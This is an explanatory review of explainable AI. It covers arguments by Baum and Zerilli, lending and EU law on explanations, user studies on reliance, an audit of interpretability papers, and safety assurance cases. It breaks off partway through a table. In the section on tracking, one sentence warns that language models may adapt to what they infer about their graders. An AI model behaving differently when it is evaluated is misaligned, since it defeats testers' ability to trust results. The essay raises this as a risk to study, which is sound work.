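The problem is worse if Herbert had put April in his own top three. The system may be biased against her, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. Baum and colleagues describe a dilemma in which the recommendation is pointless if the person and the system agree, but if they disagree, the person can't make a well-founded choice without knowing the system's reasons.

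Both halves of the dilemma are slightly weaker than they look. Agreement is useful because a second opinion reached independently can make Herbert more confident. When they disagree, he could go by whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that the two track records may be equally good, and that it is often difficult to establish who was right about a job applicant. This reply is fair for hiring but less convincing for loans, where a bank can count defaults, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

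Baum and colleagues recommend resolving disagreements with *reason explanations*, which list the most relevant considerations for and against a recommendation and how strong each one is. Herbert and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how a fact bears on the recommendation. Suppose April studied at Yale, but got in because her mother bribed the university. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the system treated the bribe as a mark against her character, as cancelling the value of her degree, or as both, and he might agree with only one of these.

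Reason explanations can help only if they are correct. Baum and colleagues want them to contain information that contributed to the output, not "confabulations". But they recognise that the reasons inside a neural network may be inaccessible, or may not exist in a form people can follow. In that case, they would accept reasons drawn from a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar inputs. Herbert could then be weighing a reason that the original system never used, which would undermine the claim that the explanation puts him in a position to know what he is doing.

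They also allow exceptions when there is no time to explain. If self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, it may be right to let them act alone, even if nobody is directly responsible for a particular stop.

### Zerilli's argument

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified without knowing how the system computed it. The argument concerns supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and runs roughly as follows:

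1. When a machine takes over a job from a person, we should hold its decisions to the standards we apply to people in that job, unless there is a special reason not to.
2. We usually judge people's decisions from explanations that cite their beliefs and aims. We don't ask how their brains produced the decision, and brains are at least as difficult to follow as neural networks.
3. An explanation with this *intentional structure* is short enough for the person affected to understand.
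4. If the explanation also *tracks* the system's behaviour, so that people can use it to predict outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs, they have evidence that the factors it cites were really at work.
5. Someone who knows the standards of the field, such as fair lending, can use those factors to judge whether the decision was a good one.
6. Explanation methods can often produce such explanations of learned systems.

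Therefore an explanation that has intentional structure and tracks the system's behaviour is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified.

To illustrate the third step, Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains during the vote, but residents would learn much more from hearing that it thought the ban was needed to protect recreational areas.

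An image classifier illustrates the fifth and sixth steps. Researchers used LIME to find that a network that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, which was common in its training pictures of wolves. Zerilli describes the network as believing that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not a property of wolves can dismiss this reason without learning anything about the network's layers.

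Zerilli thinks that a short list of beliefs can be enough for tracking, and cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a 137-variable tool for assessing offenders. The study found that a simple model using age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool. But two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people, so the study doesn't show that those two variables predict the tool's output. Zerilli also thinks a few beliefs can be enough for a legal challenge. If a tool associated Hispanic heritage with high criminality, a prisoner could contest a high risk score on that basis alone.

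A good explanation in Zerilli's sense doesn't show that a decision was justified, since it may reveal a terrible reason. The conclusion also has exceptions. Sometimes a system relies on a correlation that even experts can't explain, and engineers who need to repair or improve a system have to know more about how it works.

The comparison with people in the first two steps is the weakest part of the argument. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they see, whereas a bank may apply the same model to every applicant in the country, which is a reason to hold the model to a higher standard. Zerilli also wants explanations of machines to predict at least as well as the reasons people give for their own decisions, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict. So the argument doesn't set a usable standard of accuracy.

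Explaining a decision in terms of beliefs and aims also matters less than the argument suggests. Zerilli concedes that an explanation without them may do equally well if it is short and predicts accurately, so the argument depends on those two properties. "The model refuses applicants from this postcode" is as useful to the applicant as "the model believes that people from this postcode don't repay".

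### Rudin's objection and the limits of tracking

Cynthia Rudin wants inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She objects to post hoc explanations because they are not perfectly faithful to the original model and so can mislead. Zerilli replies that a simplified explanation isn't misleading as long as it reliably tracks the system's behaviour.

Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from a list of postcodes and ignores income. The table shows what it does with 1,000 applications.

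| | Income under €20,000 | Income of €20,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode | 180 refused | 20 refused |
| Other postcode | 30 approved | 770 approved |

Someone who doesn't know about the list might explain that the model refuses people with incomes under €20,000. This explanation correctly predicts 950 of the 1,000 decisions, far better than chance. It is short and sounds like responsible lending. But it gives the wrong reason for all 180 refusals of low-income applicants, including that of the woman who earns €18,000. Rudin's objection is correct about this case, and the explanation is more misleading because its accurate predictions give people a reason to believe it.

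Stricter tracking would expose the mistake. The model still refuses the woman if engineers raise her income in the file to €30,000 and leave her postcode alone, but it approves her if they change only the postcode. Zerilli seems to have something like this in mind, since the fourth step is supposed to identify the factors that were "in fact operative", and the methods Zerilli discusses vary one feature while holding the others constant. A tracking condition that includes such tests answers much of Rudin's objection.

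However, an explanation that passes these tests must be faithful about which inputs the model depends on, so Zerilli disagrees with Rudin only about whether it must also be faithful to the steps between those inputs and the decision. Zerilli is usually right that it need not be when the aim is to judge a refusal, because the woman has the same complaint about the postcode whichever layer of the network processed it.

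Zerilli is less strict about explanations that cite a factor the model never received. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race in most data, and an explanation of its scores cites race. Zerilli grants that the explanation would be "in some measure misleading" but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. It could alert people to a racial disparity. But a court may treat using race differently from using a neutral factor that disadvantages one group, so a defendant who relied on the explanation could bring the wrong complaint.

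Two problems remain even with the stricter condition. An explanation may pass most tests across a thousand applicants and still be wrong about one of them, so anyone judging a particular refusal needs tests on that application. Tests on altered files can also mislead, because a system may behave well only on artificial inputs, as the classifier described earlier did. Zerilli assumes good faith, arguing that supervised systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. This overlooks the developer, who may have a motive to deceive, and the assumption would be risky for language models that adapt to what they infer about their graders.

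### What the law requires lenders to explain

American credit law requires lenders to disclose the cause of a refusal, because the "principal reasons" they must give under Regulation B have to be the ones they actually used. The bank in the example could comply by citing the postcode, even though that is a poor reason, but not by citing income, which sounds more sensible. Other rules, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on racial discrimination, determine whether the bank may use postcodes in this way. An accurate notice helps the applicant invoke those rules, but it doesn't have to show that the refusal was justified.

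In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) made the duty to explain much more definite than it was in the recital whose vagueness worried Palacio and colleagues.

In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, later gave her a score and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But according to the Austrian court, this information indicated that her credit standing was very good, so it couldn't account for the refusal.

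The Court of Justice ruled that people can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the agency had assessed the woman with one procedure and produced the score it gave her with another, it had to explain the first, so a plausible reconstruction is not enough. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed list of every step. A printout of a network's weights would therefore fail, even though it describes exactly what the network did.

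According to the judgment, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore requires the company to give a cause that the applicant can interpret well enough to work out what the decision means for a possible challenge. The right doesn't oblige the company to prove that its reasons were good. But the company can't refuse to give the information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

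The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is practical, but it can leave out the reason that most needs challenging. Suppose another bank requires an income of €20,000 in most postcodes and €26,000 in poor ones. An applicant from a poor district who earns €24,000 might learn that an extra €2,000 would have got her the loan. That would help her to apply again, but she wouldn't learn that the bank required a higher income because of where she lives.

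Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could apply to Herbert's rejection of April.

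The system's role is a question of causation, and a "clear and meaningful" explanation is one the person can interpret. The "main elements of the decision" might also include what Herbert saw as the reasons for it. That would come closer to a justification than anything in Regulation B or the GDPR right, but Article 86 doesn't require him to show that those reasons were good.

The date from which people can use this right is not entirely clear. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general rule, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces in its amended form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) didn't postpone Article 86 by name, but it did postpone the rules for classifying and controlling Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 probably has little practical effect before then, because it depends on a system being high-risk. The law firm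 Cobalt lists recruitment and credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old scoring model could therefore refuse loans for years without having to explain the refusals under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions. Article 86 also won't help a driver who runs into the back of the braking car, because vehicles come under Annex I and the article's right to an explanation covers only systems in Annex III.

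## Understanding and reliance: what explanations do for the people who receive them

European law requires explanations of some automated decisions so that people can contest them, and DARPA funded research on explanations so that operators could judge when to trust a machine. Both assume that explanations let people do something they otherwise couldn't. Experiments can test this assumption, but the results depend on what the experimenters measure.

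### Satisfaction, understanding, decisions and reliance

Studies of explanations measure four different outcomes:

- *Satisfaction*: how much people like an explanation, find it clear, or say that it makes them trust the system.
- *A correct mental model*: how well people understand the system. Researchers usually ask them to predict what it will do next or to describe how it decides.
- *Better decisions*: how often people who use the system reach the right answer.
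- *Appropriate reliance*: whether people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *underreliance*.

These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a remote operator supervises self-driving cars that have stopped at obstacles. Each car recommends driving on or waiting, and the operator decides. Out of 100 recommendations, 80 are correct. The table uses invented figures to compare an operator who sees only the recommendations with one who also gets a fluent explanation of each.

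| | Recommendation only | With a fluent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Success at predicting the next recommendation | 60% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 84 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The operator who gets explanations is happier and follows more good advice, but catches only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 12. This operator makes 80 correct decisions, no more than the cars would have made alone. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) uses the term *complementary team performance* for when a person and a system do better together than either would alone. The second operator's result doesn't meet that definition, though the first operator's may.

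Researchers who measure only satisfaction may recommend explanations that don't improve people's performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reported early evidence that people did not necessarily perform better with the systems they preferred and trusted more. One reason may be that people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people thought they understood devices such as zips and locks quite well until they had to explain how one works.

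Another problem with stated trust is that more of it isn't always better. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) adopts the view that trust is warranted only when the system is trustworthy. What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore separates *subjective* reliance, which people report, from *behavioural* reliance, which the researchers measured by counting how often participants chose to use the system's predictions. Even behaviour isn't a direct measure of trust, since someone may follow a machine by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the outcome. The driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues measured only opinions, so it belongs with the evidence on satisfaction.

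### What DARPA's user studies found

DARPA's programme ended in 2021, but few later efforts have been as large. According to *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, a set of slides by DARPA programme manager Turek, its user studies had 12,700 participants. About 10,800 took part on their own, for example through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a research team guided the other 1,900.

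According to Turek's slides, users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that didn't. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for unusual cases. Measures could also change over time, which is a reason to be cautious about twenty-minute experiments. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings, and the report they cite for them dates from May 2019, two years before the programme ended.

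People can have a good mental model of a system without making equally good decisions with it. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explains how a model diagnoses pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists similar images from the model's training data. In a user study, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer more effectively than they could identify the condition. The tool succeeded by the last part of DARPA's definition, conveying how a system will behave, but radiologists still have to work out whether the algorithm's answer is right.

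People's trust rose significantly more when they could also advise the system than when they only received explanations. In a driving project at the University of California, Berkeley, people gave a car advice as written rules, and the car became safer as well as more trusted. The safety gain matters more, because trust could have risen even if the car had not become safer.

### Four ways to explain a tank's decisions

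A DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University wanted people to be able to say in what circumstances they would let an AI act for them. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises several years of this work.

The team began with a simple strategy game in which an AI agent, trained by reinforcement learning, controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and has to choose which one to attack. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes the design. The 124 participants fell into four groups:

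- The control group saw the game, the agent's actions and the score.
- The saliency group also saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to.
- The rewards group instead saw bars that split the reward the agent expected from each action into types, much like a list of costs and benefits.
- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

Each participant watched the agent make 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted what it would do, and afterwards they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric.

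Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. On the prediction task, the reward bars helped more than the saliency maps, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. There was no evidence that participants improved with practice. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no configuration was clearly best.

The two measures may have disagreed partly because prediction is a crude test. If the agent values one quadrant at 100 points and another at 99, a participant who predicts an attack on the second has understood nearly everything but scores zero. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional ways of scoring predictions can give misleading results. In a later study with 69 participants, they used a "Loss in Value" measure to find out for whom their explanations worked well or badly, and when.

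The Oregon team suspected a different cause, that people can't form a coherent model of an agent that has no coherent model of its world. They built a new agent for a game based on StarCraft 2. It predicts how the game will develop, searches a tree of possible moves and picks the best. Eleven students saw part of this tree as an explanation, and eleven saw the same display without the predictions. The first group made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the second made 20. Ten students in the first group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the second. This result is encouraging but weak, because a deeper tree gives people more to talk about and the count doesn't show whether the statements were correct.

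### A structured review that helped people find flaws

The researchers noticed that these students had to invent a method for using the explanations as well as make sense of the agent. So they supplied a method based on the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the mid-1970s. A facilitator explains the game and the agent's objective. Then, for each decision, the participant says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and writes down what to learn from it. At the end, the participant draws general lessons from all the decisions.

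The main experiment compared people who used this review with people who saw the same explanations without it. The participants, who knew strategy games but had no background in AI, had to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. These flaws had arisen naturally, and the researchers scored participants against a list of ten flaws.

Participants who used the review filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < .0001). More reports could mean more false alarms, so the researchers also calculated *recall*, the share of the ten flaws that a participant found, and *precision*, the share of a participant's reports that described a real flaw. For example, a participant who files 12 reports, of which 6 describe different flaws and 6 are false alarms, has a recall of 60% and a precision of 50%. The review significantly improved both measures.

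This is one of the clearest results from DARPA's programme, and it measures something relevant to deciding whether to rely on a system. But both groups had the explanations, so the experiment shows the value of the review, not of the explanations. It also can't show which part of the review helped. Dodge and colleagues emphasise having people predict the agent's action before seeing it, which encourages them to question its choice instead of accepting it, but they did not test this step separately. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* that labelling problems may also have helped, by prompting participants to think about kinds of flaw as well as single cases.

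The Oregon researchers came to see using an explanation as a learning activity. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes a similar case for research on people working with AI in general. It notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements works well, but researchers don't yet understand when people who interact with an AI's output will do better than either the person or the AI alone. If that depends on whether people learn, an experiment that gives them one explanation at a time and no method for using it may underestimate what explanations can do.

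### Fluent explanations and overreliance

Because of language models, people now often get an explanation as a paragraph of confident prose instead of a chart of feature weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affected the decisions of 320 people, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant made 20 judgements, either about whether students would pass a course or about whether people earned more than a certain amount. For each judgement, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The others got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been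 right.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), with the clearest increase for neutral explanations. More persuasion didn't produce more reliance, perhaps because participants found the extreme versions unconvincing.

Following an AI that is usually right ought to improve accuracy, so the two results look inconsistent. The reason they aren't is that people also followed more of its wrong predictions. In a choice between two options,

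accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*),

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its correct predictions that people follow, and *w* is the share of its wrong ones. Suppose *a* is 0.7. If an explanation raises *c* from 0.85 to 0.89 and *w* from 0.60 to 0.70, accuracy stays at about 71%. Marusich and colleagues found this kind of pattern in an exploratory analysis. Participants who saw only predictions were fairly good at telling right ones from wrong ones, and those who got explanations were less so.

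This is hard to reconcile with Turek's conclusion that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. An image showing that a classifier relied on snow instead of the animal reveals its mistake, whereas a language model can write a reasonable-sounding paragraph for either answer. It also matters that GPT-4o could give people little information that wasn't already in the table in front of them.

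The result on accuracy fits earlier work. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules often improved people's performance no more than the AI's prediction alone did. People with an explained prediction usually do better than people with no AI, but most of that gain can come from the prediction, so it matters which of these two groups a study uses for comparison: people with the prediction alone or people with no AI.

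### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one after the other. Their 27 participants had to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, which was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map. They could change their answer after seeing each one. The table shows how often they were right and how confident they felt on a five-point scale.

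| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate and no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident and no more accurate.

A second experiment gave 100 people similar puzzles and one kind of support each. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People without AI scored 24.6%. The four groups with AI saw either its answer alone or its answer with a language-model explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

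In a third experiment, 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. On this task, explanations from ChatGPT-5 made a large difference. The next table compares the two tasks. "Corrected" means that the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| Task and support | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
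|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and catch more wrong ones. The group given these explanations was the only one in that experiment to beat the AI's own 60%, but it still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

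Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the passage more easily than they can check a paragraph about shapes against a grid of pictures, and a bad step in the argument may reveal a wrong answer. If this is the reason, the LSAT explanations helped by justifying the answer rather than describing how the model reached it, and they could have been useful without being faithful.

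The comparison between tasks calls for caution because the models also differed. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than ChatGPT-5, and the puzzle probabilities came from a third system whose mistakes may have been easier to spot. With only 20 people in each group, the differences in error correction on the puzzles were also not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

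Researchers have tried two main ways to reduce overreliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. One is to make people consider the evidence for themselves, as the Oregon review does by asking for a prediction first. The other is to tell people more about the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of how certain it is.

Information about certainty can also be used to decide whether the person or the AI should answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated accuracy on the puzzles under a rule that used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any group of participants. The rule did not require explaining any answer, but they worked it out afterwards from existing answers, so it still needs its own test.

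### An audit of 617 papers

Because satisfaction, accuracy and reliance often diverge, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who develop explanation methods routinely test them on users. For *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, they searched abstracts from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

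| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Show a concrete practical effect in experiments | 76% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Propose a new way to evaluate explanations | 17% |
| Define explainability or interpretability mathematically | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |

The questions cover what papers claim to do, not how well they do it. A paper counts as testing faithfulness even if its test is poor. Likewise, the 76% includes any paper that used explanations to improve a model's accuracy in an experiment, so the figure is compatible with Moshkovitz and colleagues' complaint that explanations rarely affect real work.

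To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Errors of this size matter most for rare answers. If only 3% of papers ran user studies, and the model wrongly counted 8% of the rest, the audit would report about 11%. The figure for user studies hardly varied between conferences, which doesn't rule out such errors because a model that made the same mistake everywhere would also produce stable figures. Still, no plausible error rate would eliminate the gap between 77% and 11%.

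The scope of the audit is a bigger limitation. It leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so it describes machine learning researchers, not everyone who studies explanations. At two neighbouring conferences in 2025, on computer vision and language processing, the share with user studies was between 19% and 20%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also criticise post hoc methods specifically, but the audit classed about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanation. The overall percentages therefore don't describe post hoc research on its own.

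### What 34 users of these methods reported

The researchers also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of the 43 respondents, they excluded nine who had used only inherently interpretable models. Most of the other 34 worked at universities.

Twenty-four of the 34 had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Asked why they chose their method, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 its popularity, and 10 the rigorous research behind it. Only four had checked their explanations with a user study, and eight had not checked them at all. Fifteen didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users.

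Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part, and cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The respondents may well have benefited, but the survey has the same weakness as any other user satisfaction score, since many of them had no way to know whether the methods had helped.

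### Whether to put foundations first

*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) grew out of a workshop that several of its authors organised in 2023. They had asked for work on practical applications and were surprised by how little they received. Srinivas writes that without agreed definitions or evaluations, it is hard to say whether the field has made progress.

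Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give these foundations priority over new methods, though they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods. They exempt research on the insides of models whose main goal is scientific understanding. Everyone else should be able to answer five questions about a paper:

1. Does it define precisely what the explanation is for?
2. Could an experiment refute its claims?
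3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits its aim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, and not just claim to improve trust?
5. Does it test the method on people doing the task it is meant for?

They recognise that experiments with people are slow and expensive, and suggest automated scores as a cheaper complement, but only after researchers have shown that a score predicts how well people do on a particular task. They also allow that an explanation may not need to be faithful when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one output, which fits the LSAT result.

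Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three objections. One is that many current methods are so flawed that building foundations on them would be a waste, and researchers should try new ones instead. They reply that foundations, as they understand them, are goals and tests that would apply to future methods too. Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, whereas theory may take years. The paper's reply is that careful groundwork saves effort on dead ends in the long run. This is possible, but the paper offers no evidence for it.

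The most serious objection is that explainability might develop as deep learning did, where methods came first and theory still lags behind. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that research on explanations lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had in falling error rates on shared benchmarks.

This answer is convincing, but it supports only part of their programme. Deep learning advanced without a formal definition of intelligence, or even of image recognition, because researchers could measure whether their systems worked. The Oregon team likewise needed no mathematical definition of explanation to find that a structured review roughly doubled the number of problems people reported. The case for better evaluation is therefore much stronger than the case for formal definitions, except where researchers need a definition to know what to measure. The paper comes close to this view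 when it says that a statement of the problem need not be purely mathematical.

Srinivas hopes that the field will one day have its own ImageNet, the labelled photo collection that was for years the benchmark for image recognition. The paper more cautiously rejects a universal benchmark for studies with people, because tasks and users differ too much. Experiments by Cohen and colleagues support this view. A benchmark built from their visual puzzles would have ranked language-model explanations no higher than a bare answer, while one built from their LSAT questions would have ranked the explanations much higher.

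## Assurance: justified confidence in future behaviour

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting, and it mainly concerns future behaviour. For example, the claim "this car brakes safely for merging vehicles on dry city streets in daylight" covers thousands of encounters that haven't happened yet, but not snow or motorways.

Explanations usually concern past events, and even a faithful account of yesterday's emergency stop may not help a passenger predict what the car will do tomorrow. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a dangerous car because it sends reassuring messages, or distrust a safe one after a single hard stop. Good evidence about the car can justify people's trust, but the fact that they trust it doesn't show how it will behave.

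Verification means checking a system against a specification. It supplies much of the evidence for assurance, but only where someone can write the specification. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues studied an experimental autonomous vehicle and found that perception was difficult to specify (*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, 2019). Engineers can specify how quickly the brakes must reach full pressure, but not which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

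Researchers have therefore tried to verify narrower properties. A classifier *f* is *pointwise robust* at an input *x* if f(y) = f(x) for every *y* within a distance η of *x*, so that tiny changes to an image don't change its label. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the choice of η is arbitrary, that nobody can list every *x* the car will meet, and that an attacker can simply cover up a stop sign. A robust classifier can also be wrong. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in an image where it is robust, it will make the same mistake on every image within η of that one.

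### The parts of an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require safety cases. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate symbol for each kind of part in the argument.

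The table sets out a small case for the braking car. The test results are invented.

| Part | Its role | In the car's case |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A true-or-false statement about the system | The car brakes acceptably safely for merging vehicles |
| Context | The setting in which the claim should hold | City streets, dry roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h, one version of the software |
| Strategy | The way smaller claims support the main one | The car can fail to brake hard when it must, or brake hard when it needn't, so argue that both are rare enough |
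| Supporting claim 1 | | The car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 merges that require hard braking |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Facts that support a claim directly | 3,000 such merges in tests, with no failures |
| Supporting claim 2 | | The car brakes hard needlessly less than once per 100,000 km |
| Evidence for claim 2 | | 300,000 km of test driving, with no needless hard stops |
| Assumption | A statement accepted without support | The tests resemble the traffic the car will meet |
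| Defeater | A reason to doubt the argument | Test drivers covered the 300,000 km around midday, when shadows are short |

If the car failed in 1 merge in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 merges without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tests therefore support the first claim with roughly 95% confidence, and the same calculation works for the kilometres. Rarer failures require much more testing. To show with the same confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million km, testers would have to drive about 300 million km without one, and they might have to start again after a major software update.

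The case still needs a reason for calling these rates acceptable. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the system with a careful and competent human driver, which would require finding out how often such drivers brake hard for no reason.

### Two kinds of defeater

The defeater in the table is serious because the car has already braked for a shadow. It removes the reason for thinking that the car doesn't brake needlessly in low sun, since midday driving can't represent all daylight driving, but it doesn't show that the car does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, call this an *undercutting* defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. If testers recorded four needless hard stops in 20,000 km of early-evening driving, they would have a rebutting defeater for the second claim.

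The manufacturer could respond by testing in low sun, improving the detector, or narrowing the context to exclude the hours near sunrise and sunset. Narrowing the context takes little work and makes the argument sound again, but it protects people only if something stops the car from driving itself at those hours.

To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for hazards the case omits, personal bias and gaps in testing, or building a counter-case to refute the claim. They treat how to turn the remaining doubts into a single level of confidence as a research topic. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the 2023 Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) standard lets engineers draw a challenge to any part of an argument, support it with its own evidence, and mark it as defeated once they have answered it.

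### How AMLAS organises the evidence for learned components

With conventional software, engineers can break down a safety requirement into specifications for each piece of code and verify each piece. With a learned component, the training data largely takes the place of the specification, so a safety case has to include arguments about data. The AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, divides this work into six stages. Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, and developers fill in the template with evidence as they go. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs.

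| Stage | What developers have to show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when one is within 80 metres, and report a non-existent one in under 1% |
| 2. Requirements | That targets for the model capture those requirements | Score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs |
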